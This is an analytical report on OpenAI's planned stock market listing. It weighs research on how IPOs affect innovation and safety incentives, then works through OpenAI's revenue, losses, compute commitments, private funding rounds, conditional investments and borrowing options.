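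Companies that withdraw may have worse prospects to begin with, so Bernstein compared companies using something outside their control, the movement of the NASDAQ stock index in the two months after each filing. Companies often withdraw when the market falls during that time, and a short fall has little to do with the quality of any one company's research. Companies that filed in the same year should therefore be similar however the index moved after they filed, except that more of them went public when the market did well.

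Invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose 90 of every 100 companies complete their IPO in a good market and 70 of every 100 in a bad one. Suppose also that the patents of the good-market group later score 0.08 lower, on average, on a scale where a typical patent scores 1. Only 20 companies in every 100 listed because the market was good. If the market affected patents in no other way, those 20 must account for the whole gap, and the effect of listing on each is

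0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40.

Bernstein measures a patent's importance by its citations, because later inventors tend to cite important patents more often. In an early draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2011), he divided each patent's citations by the average for other patents granted in the same year and field. A patent with 12 citations would score 1.5 if that average were 8.

Bernstein found that going public reduced this measure of novelty by 40% over the five years after the filing. The number of patents did not change, but the companies worked on safer projects. Leading inventors became more likely to leave, and the work of those who stayed got worse. The newly public companies also hired new inventors and bought other businesses. Purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios over those five years and were better than their own. As a check, he looked at market movements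 outside the weeks after the filing, which could not affect whether a company listed, and found that they had no effect on later innovation.

One explanation is that managers who fear for their jobs choose projects they can easily explain to the stock market. In the 2011 draft, Bernstein found that novelty fell less, and fewer inventors left, at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to remove. This finding supports the case for a listed OpenAI with a board that outside shareholders cannot replace. The evidence is only suggestive, because companies with powerful chief executives may differ in other ways.

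These results give OpenAI's claim some support, but the 40% figure should not be applied directly to OpenAI. Most companies in the sample were far smaller and listed at an earlier stage of their growth. OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares in tender offers, so some of the loss of motivation that can follow an IPO may already have happened. Patents are also a poor record of work at an AI company that keeps many of its best methods secret. Much of OpenAI's research depends on compute, which makes access to capital more important than it was for a software company in 1995. *IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein, 2012) states that its results do not show that IPOs are bad for innovation overall, and concludes that the timing of a listing is particularly important, which is close to what OpenAI said about its own choice.

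In a 2015 paper, John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared investment by listed American companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and responded less when their opportunities improved, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Asker and his colleagues concluded that pressure for short-term results was distorting investment. Their argument assumes that a private company has a few owners who are willing and able to wait for returns. OpenAI has many outside investors who have paid prices that only rapid growth can justify, so in this key respect it resembles a listed company. It also showed little sign of underinvesting in 2026.

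### Whether a listing would make OpenAI safer

The argument that a listing is dangerous starts from Altman's "very strange decision". If OpenAI were listed and wanted to delay a new model for six months because it behaved badly, its share price would probably fall at once, and its managers would know this when they decided. In September 2026, Altman cited safety as a reason to wait before listing. Bernstein's findings also support the argument, because managers under market pressure seem to prefer work with predictable returns, which much safety research doesn't offer.

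Private companies also feel pressure to hurry, however. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and propose an international body that could slow development when necessary. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his counterpart at Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Anthropic was private at the time, and Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company. If both feel unable to slow down, competition probably affects their pace more than whether they are listed.

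In arguing for going public, Friar welcomed having outsiders check the company's books, though she was talking about finances. The argument also applies to safety, because a company can be sued if its S-1 leaves out an important risk. A private company can keep the same risks secret unless another law requires it to report them. The pension funds that objected to SpaceX's bylaws were defending the investor lawsuits that help enforce such disclosures.

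Anthropic's S-1 is an early example of this disclosure. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is an unusual warning to give prospective investors. Mowshowitz was still unimpressed. He thinks Anthropic mentioned the danger only briefly, played down how much it would give up for safety and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. But he learned a good deal from the document about who could overrule whom, and concluded that the founders and employees together could override the trust that is supposed to guard the mission.

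Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a risk that falls mainly on other people may not have to be disclosed until it threatens the company's revenue. A listed OpenAI would have to warn that a dangerous model could bring lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers, but it would not necessarily have to publish any test results that alarmed its researchers.

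## How much money OpenAI needs

Altman expected an IPO because OpenAI would need a lot of capital, and the company's later forecasts show roughly how much. In July 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. The forecast comes from a presentation for a computing deal. The Financial Times reported on the presentation, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compared it with earlier plans. OpenAI expected annual revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and compute and infrastructure to cost about $856 billion over the five years. *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese news item on the same presentation, gives total expected revenue for the period as $840 billion. Compute and infrastructure would therefore cost slightly more than OpenAI's total revenue, even without counting staff or marketing.

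The numbers that reach the press come from leaked documents and from investors, and they often measure different things under similar names.

### Revenue

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), by a newsletter writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, takes these figures from audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified. The 2025 total was almost exactly the $13 billion that Altman had disputed on the BG2 podcast, though he may have meant the faster pace of sales by that autumn.

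OpenAI's revenue grew unevenly in 2026, rising 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) attributes the third-quarter jump to new models, price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. The second-quarter figures imply about $5.7 billion for the first quarter, so OpenAI took in roughly $22.4 billion in nine months.

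Fast-growing companies often prefer to quote annualized revenue, also called a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue, or about $4.2 billion a month. The $50 billion was a projection, and many customers could still cancel. A run rate is a good guide to the next 12 months only if sales hold steady. It is too low if sales keep growing and too high if the month was unusually good.

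Companies also differ in what they count, and *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) describes the confusion this caused that autumn. In August, reporters put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion, including money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its own cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. On 29 September Axios reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion, and nine days later the Financial Times reported nearly $50 billion. The higher figure apparently started with an investor's estimate, after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% in three months. The investor may have added 70% to $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. In another account, investors were trying to match how Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners.

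OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The 2026 figure looks safe, since OpenAI needed about $12.6 billion in the last quarter to reach it and three months at September's pace would bring in $12.5 billion. Reaching $105 billion would be much harder, because revenue would have to grow by nearly a third in every quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) also cautions that it is unclear whether the $105 billion is revenue for the year or a run rate. If OpenAI begins 2027 at its forecast run rate of $70 billion and climbs steadily to $105 billion, it will take in about $88 billion that year.

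### What the money goes on

Zitron's figures divide OpenAI's costs into four groups, here in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing the product, which for OpenAI mostly means running its models for users. It fell from 72 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024 to 57 cents in 2025. On this measure, OpenAI earns more from its users than it spends serving them, although companies have some freedom in deciding whether to count the cost of serving free users as cost of revenue.

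OpenAI spent more on research and development than its total revenue in both years. In 2025, $10.59 billion of that spending went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes most of it was for training models. In total, Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion that year, half of OpenAI's costs. Staff costs are harder to identify because employees work in all four areas and OpenAI pays them partly in shares.

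### Reconciling the losses

Depending on the measure, OpenAI lost $8.5 billion, $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion in 2025. The $20.9 billion is the operating loss in the table. To get from there to the widely quoted $38.5 billion, OpenAI's accountants first added a charge of $41.55 billion for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants. Interest and other items then reduced the loss by about $2.1 billion:

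20.92 + 41.55 − 2.12 = $60.35 billion.

The $41.55 billion charge was an accounting loss that used no cash. Some investors held rights that could turn into shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as a liability. As OpenAI's valuation rose, the liability grew, and the increase counted as a loss. The restructuring gave investors ordinary stock, so another charge of that size is less likely.

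The last step takes away the part of the loss that belonged to outside owners of OpenAI's subsidiaries:

60.35 − 17.87 − 3.95 = $38.53 billion.

Zitron describes this as removing costs, but it only divides the loss among different owners. OpenAI had still spent the money.

Zitron also reported a net loss of $3.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which Rogelberg quotes alongside the $38.5 billion. The smaller figure probably doesn't mean OpenAI's finances suddenly improved, because a net loss can shrink when paper gains offset spending or when other owners bear more of the loss. In the second quarter, OpenAI's operating loss was $10.1 billion, even on an adjusted basis that leaves out some costs.

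In early December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion "last quarter", compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Anthropic's filing lists its $567 million loss under the third quarter of 2026, so the OpenAI figure also covers July to September. The Wall Street Journal had reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. Most of the $2.6 billion difference is probably stock-based pay, which the larger figure includes and companies usually leave out of adjusted results. Paying employees in shares reduces the existing owners' share of the company but uses no cash.

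Fewer reports cover OpenAI's actual cash use. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) puts it at $8.5 billion in 2025, far less than the operating loss. Stock-based pay and unpaid bills would each explain part of the gap, since OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) puts cash use at $45 billion for 2026, about 80% above the company's earlier forecast, and at another $40 billion for 2027. The adjusted operating losses of the second and third quarters amount to $42 billion a year, close to the 2026 figure for cash use, so the operating loss had become a fairly good guide to cash use.

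### The compute plan

Altman said the $1.4 trillion of commitments that Gerstner asked about in late 2025 covered about eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that OpenAI had raised its forecast to $750 billion by July. The figure in the presentation that month was $856 billion.

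The shorter period explains only part of the reduction in February. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years, which is still far more than $600 billion. OpenAI may have planned to buy less, buy later or leave out its less certain deals. It may also have stopped counting construction that other companies would pay for. The July figure is again close to the old pace, although Stan warns that it covers "infrastructure" as well as compute and may not be comparable with February's.

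*OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张) lists several of the main suppliers. *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes another deal, in which the chipmaker Nvidia will back the first phase of a project in Ohio with up to $105 billion. The table gives the size of some of these deals in gigawatts, a measure of the electric power that the data centers can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

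| Supplier | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | No published timetable |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Over eight years |
| Oracle | 6 gigawatts | Mostly still in development in September 2026 |
| Broadcom | 1.3 gigawatts of custom chips | Fiscal 2027 |
| Ohio complex, with Nvidia's backing | Up to about 8 gigawatts | First 0.8 gigawatts by 2028 |

Amazon's contract would cost about $17 billion a year if OpenAI paid in equal installments. Oracle's is probably the most expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That would average about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue in 2026.

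OpenAI's signed cloud contracts are the commitments most likely to be binding. Oracle reports $638 billion of future revenue from contracts with all its customers, and accounting rules let it count only enforceable agreements. A letter of intent is much weaker. In 2025 Nvidia signed one to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed its chips, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). For deals between these extremes, outsiders can only guess how easily OpenAI could leave. Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports that some critics doubt OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments. They could find answers to many of their questions in the contracts filed with a public S-1.

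In most of these deals, the supplier pays for construction and OpenAI pays for computing once the data center is running. Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion on equipment and buildings in its 2027 fiscal year, and plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. Because suppliers pay first, OpenAI's compute plan could grow while its forecast of cash use through 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. The arrangement also means OpenAI's largest bills come late, when it may have little freedom to reduce them.

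### How long $122 billion lasts

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a private round that closed in March 2026. Suppose that investors pay in everything they committed, and that OpenAI uses cash at the rate of its operating loss in the third quarter. Then

$13.5 billion × 4 = $54 billion a year, and

$122 billion ÷ $54 billion = 2.26 years, or about 27 months.

At the $45 billion of cash that OpenAI expected to use in 2026, the money would last about 33 months.

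Both sums hold revenue and costs constant, which is unrealistic for a company whose revenue had just grown by half in one quarter. The next table shows cases in which both grow. Each case begins with a quarter like the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $10 billion and costs were $23.5 billion. The growth rates are invented, and cash use again equals the operating loss.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Cost growth per quarter | How long $122 billion lasts |
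|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 27 months |
| 10% | 0% | Indefinitely: OpenAI breaks even after using about $76 billion |
| 0% | 5% | 21 months |
| 10% | 5% | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 20 months |
| 20% | 10% | Indefinitely, but only just: it uses about $115 billion first |

If OpenAI's revenue grows by 10% and its costs grow by 5%, its loss rises slightly, because 5% of $23.5 billion in costs is more than 10% of $10 billion in revenue. If both grow by 10%, the loss also grows by 10%, and the money runs out sooner than it would with no growth. Compute makes up most of the costs, so how much money OpenAI needs depends largely on how much of each extra dollar of revenue it spends on compute.

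OpenAI expects $70 billion more revenue in 2027 than in 2026 but only $5 billion less cash use, which implies that it will spend the other $65 billion. If 2027 revenue were 20% below the forecast, at $84 billion, and OpenAI spent as planned, it would use $61 billion of cash instead of $40 billion.

A fuller estimate can start from the cash OpenAI already had, roughly $25 billion at the end of 2025. Adding the $122 billion and subtracting two years of expected cash use leaves

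25 + 122 − 45 − 40 = $62 billion at the end of 2027.

If the July forecast of a $278 billion shortfall still holds, $193 billion of it falls in the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the money runs out near the end of 2028. 中财网 similarly reports that, in the presentation, the March money runs out during 2028. But OpenAI has since overshot its 2026 forecast by about $20 billion, so the July total may be out of date.

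### Whether OpenAI could spend less

OpenAI could also cut spending if it expected to run short of money. In 2025 its operating loss would have been only about $1.7 billion without research and development, so most of the loss came from building better models. It could save tens of billions of dollars without stopping training altogether. Its suppliers might also rather accept delayed payments than lose a customer on whom so much of their growth depends.

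OpenAI showed signs of restraint in 2026. In February it told investors to expect less spending on compute than its earlier announcements had implied, and its deal with Nvidia shrank. It had also set aside a plan to gain more control over its data centers. But it revived that plan in July, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026), and committed $20 billion to a new project in Georgia.

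In September a person familiar with the figures told the New York Times that OpenAI still felt very short of compute (鲍 and 张). In October the company was negotiating for more capacity from the United Arab Emirates, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). OpenAI had trimmed some of its announcements, but its spending had gone up.

Slowing down would also reduce OpenAI's revenue, because it needs compute to serve customers as well as to train models, and users can switch to Anthropic or Google if its models fall behind. Delays outside OpenAI's control may still save it some cash. Broadcom has said that land, power and finished data center buildings will determine when its chips can go into use, and OpenAI would presumably pay later for capacity that arrived late. But it would also have less computing to sell, which would lower its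 revenue forecast.

Even if OpenAI cut its forecast shortfall sharply, it would probably still need to raise money. Under the July forecast, it needs about $131 billion more by 2030, after counting the $122 billion round and the cash it held at the start of 2026. If it cut the five-year shortfall by a third before subtracting those funds, it would still need about $38 billion. This explains why OpenAI wants so much outside capital, but the money could come from private investors, lenders or suppliers as well as from the stock market. The need for capital also does not explain the timing of the filing. In June 2026, OpenAI had closed its largest funding round only three months earlier, and it had enough money to last into 2028 if investors paid what they had promised.

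## How far private funding can go

The March 2026 funding round is the best evidence that OpenAI did not need to go public. On March 31, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. A post-money valuation includes the cash raised in the round, so investors valued the company at $730 billion without it and were buying 14.3% of the shares (122 ÷ 852). The largest IPO up to then, by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, had raised about $29 billion.

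Three companies promised 90% of the $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI said it also raised over $3 billion through banks from individuals, a group it had not sold to before. That leaves about $9 billion from Microsoft and many investment funds.

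| Investor | Commitment | Share of the round | Other business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | 41% | Sells it cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 25% | Sells it chips |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | 25% | Develops data centers with it |
| Individuals, through banks | Over $3 billion | About 2.5% | None |
| Microsoft and investment funds | About $9 billion | 7% | Microsoft sells it cloud computing |

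A supplier has reasons to invest that a pension fund lacks. OpenAI's contract with Amazon averages about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover OpenAI's Amazon bills for nearly three years. The money also supports a large customer for Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips. When Amazon announced the investment, it also announced that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Investors without such ties put in $12 billion at most.

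Even $12 billion would once have been very hard for a private company to raise. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2020) traces part of the change to a 1996 US law. Before then, a private company that sold shares in several states had to satisfy each state's securities rules, and a private investment fund could generally have no more than 100 investors. The law overrode the state rules for most private share sales and let funds have more investors if those investors were rich enough. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that older startups then raised more capital and could grow to sizes that few private companies used to reach.

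They attribute the resulting fall in IPOs to founders' preference for keeping control, not to a failure of the stock market. Because more investors now compete to fund them, founders can insist on staying private for longer. Altman's comment that it is "wonderful to be a private company" fits this well. But the startups they studied typically raised tens of millions of dollars at a time, while OpenAI was losing about $150 million a day by the third quarter of 2026. The supply of private money had clearly grown, but nobody knew whether it had grown enough to cover losses that large.

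### The condition on Amazon's money

Committed capital is money that investors have promised, and Amazon's promise came with conditions. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed companies must file after major events, gives the terms. Amazon had to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March and another $35 billion once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or completed an IPO or direct listing in the United States, whichever came first. (In a direct listing, existing shares start trading without the company having to sell new ones.) Amazon could also choose to buy some or all of the second group of shares earlier. The agreement would end if Amazon had not invested the money by 31 December 2028.

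The notice does not describe the milestones. The Information reported in February that one possible condition was achieving AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Bloomberg likewise called the alternative to a listing a technological milestone. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) objected that the February headlines about a $110 billion round made the money sound more certain than it was.

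Going public was therefore one way for OpenAI to get Amazon's $35 billion, which made up 29% of the private money in the March round. Without Amazon's money, OpenAI had raised $87 billion, which would last about 19 months instead of 27 at the third quarter's rate of loss. Amazon had also agreed to pay the March price per share even if it bought after a listing, so OpenAI could expect the full amount even if its shares had fallen below that price on the exchange.

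OpenAI's investors had made funding conditional on a change in the company before. When it raised $40 billion in March 2025, SoftBank's terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before the deadline.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not listed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), citing a securities filing, dates $13.7 billion of this to the second quarter and $21.3 billion to after the end of June. Amazon did not say whether it paid because OpenAI had met the milestones or by choice. Meeting them would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, so the two separate payments suggest that at least the first was voluntary. However, Amazon had until the end of 2028 to buy at a fixed price, and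 a buyer with that right usually does better to wait. If it did pay early by choice, it may have wanted OpenAI, its customer, to have the cash.

When OpenAI announced its draft S-1 on 8 June, at least $21.3 billion and possibly the whole $35 billion was still outstanding. OpenAI was guaranteed this money only if it reached the milestones or completed a listing. Submitting a draft did not release any of it, but the terms gave OpenAI a reason to prepare for a listing, though that reason no longer applied by August.

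### The autumn round

OpenAI went back to private investors in September 2026, six months after closing the March round. CNBC reported that OpenAI described the new round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. Bridge investors expect to hold private shares only briefly, so even this private funding depended partly on the prospect of a listing.

Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Some investors resisted the price, according to Dina, who cites documents seen by the Financial Times. By 22 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and it asked for signatures by the end of the following week.

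On 30 October, the day of the deadline, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also cut the amount it was seeking, to about $20 billion. Dina (2026) adds in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell. A week later OpenAI held a first close, at which some investors complete their purchases while the round stays open for others. It raised $11 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund, took part. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had originally wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, slightly higher than in other reports.

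The round was still unfinished on 1 December, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the newspaper's figure of about $11 billion secured. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces a social media post of 12 November that attributes the higher figure of $15 billion to CNBC. The $11 billion figure is safer because the Financial Times drew on six people familiar with the fundraising and published almost three weeks after the post. The other $4 billion may have been promises that investors had not yet signed.

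Most reports do not make clear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. CNBC, which broke the story of the lower price, reported that it does not, and Bloomberg described the earlier $1.4 trillion in the same way. It is therefore best read as a pre-money valuation. If OpenAI raised the full $20 billion, its post-money valuation would be $1.27 trillion. The difference is small here, but it was $122 billion in March, so anyone comparing share prices has to set the new pre-money figure against the old post-money one:

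1,250 ÷ 852 = 1.47.

Someone who bought in March had gained 47% on paper, assuming OpenAI issued no other shares in the meantime.

#### Why investors held back

Investors told the Financial Times that they lacked a clear picture of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was using cash. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) also mentions confusion over whether annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion or about $50 billion. Anthropic's listing gave investors somewhere else to put their money. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown any interest in the round, and that persuading existing investors had taken "lots of arm twisting". In March, by contrast, individuals had invested over $3 billion.

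One advantage of staying private is that OpenAI can keep its accounts secret, but here that secrecy seems to have cost it money. Investors in a private round see only what the company chooses to show them, without the SEC's review or the legal liability that comes with a public S-1.

Some of the trouble came from falling markets. The Nasdaq index fell 2.9% on the day of the deadline and closed 7.8% below its record of 6 October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost 12% the day before. A listing would not have helped with this part of the problem, because public investors were selling too. But OpenAI had already lowered its price a week before the deadline, ahead of the heavy selling, so investors' doubts about the valuation must have had other causes as well.

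OpenAI answered that it was growing fast. Friar told CNBC on 6 November that the business had grown 70% from one quarter to the next, that its business with other companies had doubled, and that the round was still open. The 70% is presumably the growth in annualized revenue she had cited before, which is compatible with quarterly revenue rising almost 50%. Annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September, after 70% growth, implies about $29 billion at the end of June, or $2.4 billion a month. That fits second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, and steady growth from there would bring in a little over $10 billion in the third quarter, close to what OpenAI reported.

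In March, OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Dividing the valuation by that annual figure shows how much investors were paying for each dollar of revenue.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March round | $852 billion | $24 billion | About 36 |
| September price, with revenue as some investors understood it | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | 20 |
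| September price, with the lower revenue | $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| October price | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

Investors who had believed the $70 billion revenue figure learned that the shares were 40% more expensive relative to revenue than they had thought. The October price cut offset less than half of that difference. OpenAI would have had to accept a valuation of $1 trillion to return to 20 times revenue.

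The table also supports Friar, because even the September price was lower relative to revenue than the price investors had paid in March. If investors cared mainly about growth, shares at that price should have looked like a bargain. They were evidently more concerned about costs, and growth alone does not resolve that concern when a company's losses are growing too.

#### What the shortfall measures

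The round was small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI had sold 4.2% of itself for $6.6 billion in October 2024 and 13.3% for $40 billion in March 2025, based on the amounts in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, $30 billion at the lower price would have bought 2.3%. OpenAI sold less than 1% in the first close, and the $11 billion it raised would last less than 11 weeks at the third quarter's rate of loss.

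This does not mean that private investors had only $11 billion for OpenAI at any price. Suppose OpenAI had gone back to its March valuation and sold new shares at $852 billion. Raising $30 billion would then have cost its owners

30 ÷ (852 + 30) = 3.4%

of the company, about one percentage point more than at $1.25 trillion. That seems a modest sacrifice for another $19 billion. But the lower price would have applied to everyone's shares on paper, including those of employees who had been paid in stock, and it would have wiped out the gains of the March investors. It would also have given buyers in a later IPO a much lower number to start bargaining from. OpenAI seems to have preferred a smaller round to a lower valuation.

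Who buys the shares may matter as much as the price. Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put about $12 billion into the March round. The autumn round had raised about $11 billion by December, some of it from SoftBank. MGX and other investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and their deal included an option for OpenAI to lease computing capacity in the region, so they too had a commercial reason to invest.

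The two rounds suggest that purely financial investors would put roughly $10 billion at a time into a private OpenAI, and that a round as large as March's needs money from the company's suppliers. Those suppliers have already invested a great deal, and their own shareholders may eventually object to financing a customer's purchases. Two rounds are limited evidence, however. Funds might have bought more in March if the three big investors had left more for them, since OpenAI's earlier rounds had usually attracted more money than it asked for. The market was also much worse in the autumn.

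### Borrowing

OpenAI could also borrow, and so far it has borrowed little in its own name. In March 2026 it had a revolving credit facility of about $4.7 billion, which let it draw money, repay it and draw it again. Eleven named banks backed the facility, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and HSBC, and OpenAI had not drawn any of it.

In July Bank of America gave OpenAI a $520 million credit line, which made the bank one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). If the two arrangements are separate, they total about $5.2 billion, or five weeks of losses at the third quarter's rate. Reuters' second source said the bank also hoped to advise on the IPOs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fees on very large listings can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, so the prospect of a listing may have helped OpenAI get the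 loan.

Larger sums would have to come from the bond market, where the interest rate depends heavily on the borrower's credit rating. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's rate borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Many insurers, banks and cautious funds can buy only investment-grade bonds, which on S&P's scale means those rated BBB- or higher. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reports that bankers were pressing for OpenAI and Anthropic to win an investment-grade rating quickly. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, gives the target as BBB-, the same rating as Oracle's.

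Oracle made an operating profit of more than $20 billion in its latest financial year, while OpenAI made an operating loss of about the same size in 2025. The case for giving the two companies the same rating rests on OpenAI's valuation. Lenders have to be repaid before shareholders get anything, so a company that investors value at close to a trillion dollars could in principle sell many new shares before its lenders lost money. But it would have to find buyers while it was in trouble, and the autumn round showed how quickly buyers can become scarce. Money already raised in an IPO would be safer protection for lenders, so a listing would help OpenAI borrow as well as sell shares.

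A stock market listing doesn't guarantee cheap debt. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) compares two borrowings by SpaceX, which was public by then. SpaceX paid 6.65% on the most expensive part of its first corporate bonds. In October it borrowed $40 billion from private lenders, and it will pay up to 8.75% on the most expensive part.

A data center in Virginia better shows what investors charge when a project depends on a single AI company with a weak credit rating. CoreWeave, a cloud company that also supplies OpenAI, has agreed to rent the whole site for $2.94 billion over 15 years. 赵's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* reports that the developers sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds yielding 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points more than the average for bonds with the same rating. S&P rated them BB-, three steps below investment grade, and named the reliance on one speculative-grade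 tenant as a key risk. Developers would be unlikely to get better terms with an unrated tenant that has large losses.

OpenAI expects to use $40 billion of cash in 2027. If it borrowed all of that at 9.25%, it would owe

$40 billion × 0.0925 = $3.7 billion

a year in interest, more than it expects to use in an average month of 2027. At 6.65% the interest would be about $2.7 billion. OpenAI would have to find this money as well, and would eventually have to repay the $40 billion. Selling $40 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion would cost its owners about 3% of the company and leave nothing to repay. For a company that loses money, debt is mainly useful for things that will produce income soon, such as finished data centers with paying customers.

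#### Debt that suppliers carry

Most of the borrowing for OpenAI's computing appears in other companies' accounts. Oracle has $168 billion of debt and another $260 billion of data center leases that are not yet on its balance sheet. S&P estimates that about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue will come from OpenAI. These obligations led S&P to lower Oracle's credit rating to BBB- in the summer of 2026, so one more cut would take it out of investment grade.

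OpenAI owes these lenders nothing directly, but it pays for the borrowing indirectly because its suppliers have to cover their interest costs in the prices they charge. The lenders also take a risk on OpenAI, since Oracle and others can repay them comfortably only if OpenAI pays its bills. If OpenAI struggles to raise money, its suppliers will probably find it harder to borrow too. Their borrowing therefore cannot fully replace money from new shareholders, because it depends on OpenAI raising enough of that money.

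### The shareholder limit

The shareholder limits that Altman expected OpenAI to cross are presumably those in Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. The section applies to companies with more than $10 million in total assets, and OpenAI has far more. Such a company must register a class of its shares with the SEC if, on the last day of its financial year, the class has at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are, roughly, institutions, and people who earn more than $200,000 a year or are worth more than $1 million, not counting their home.

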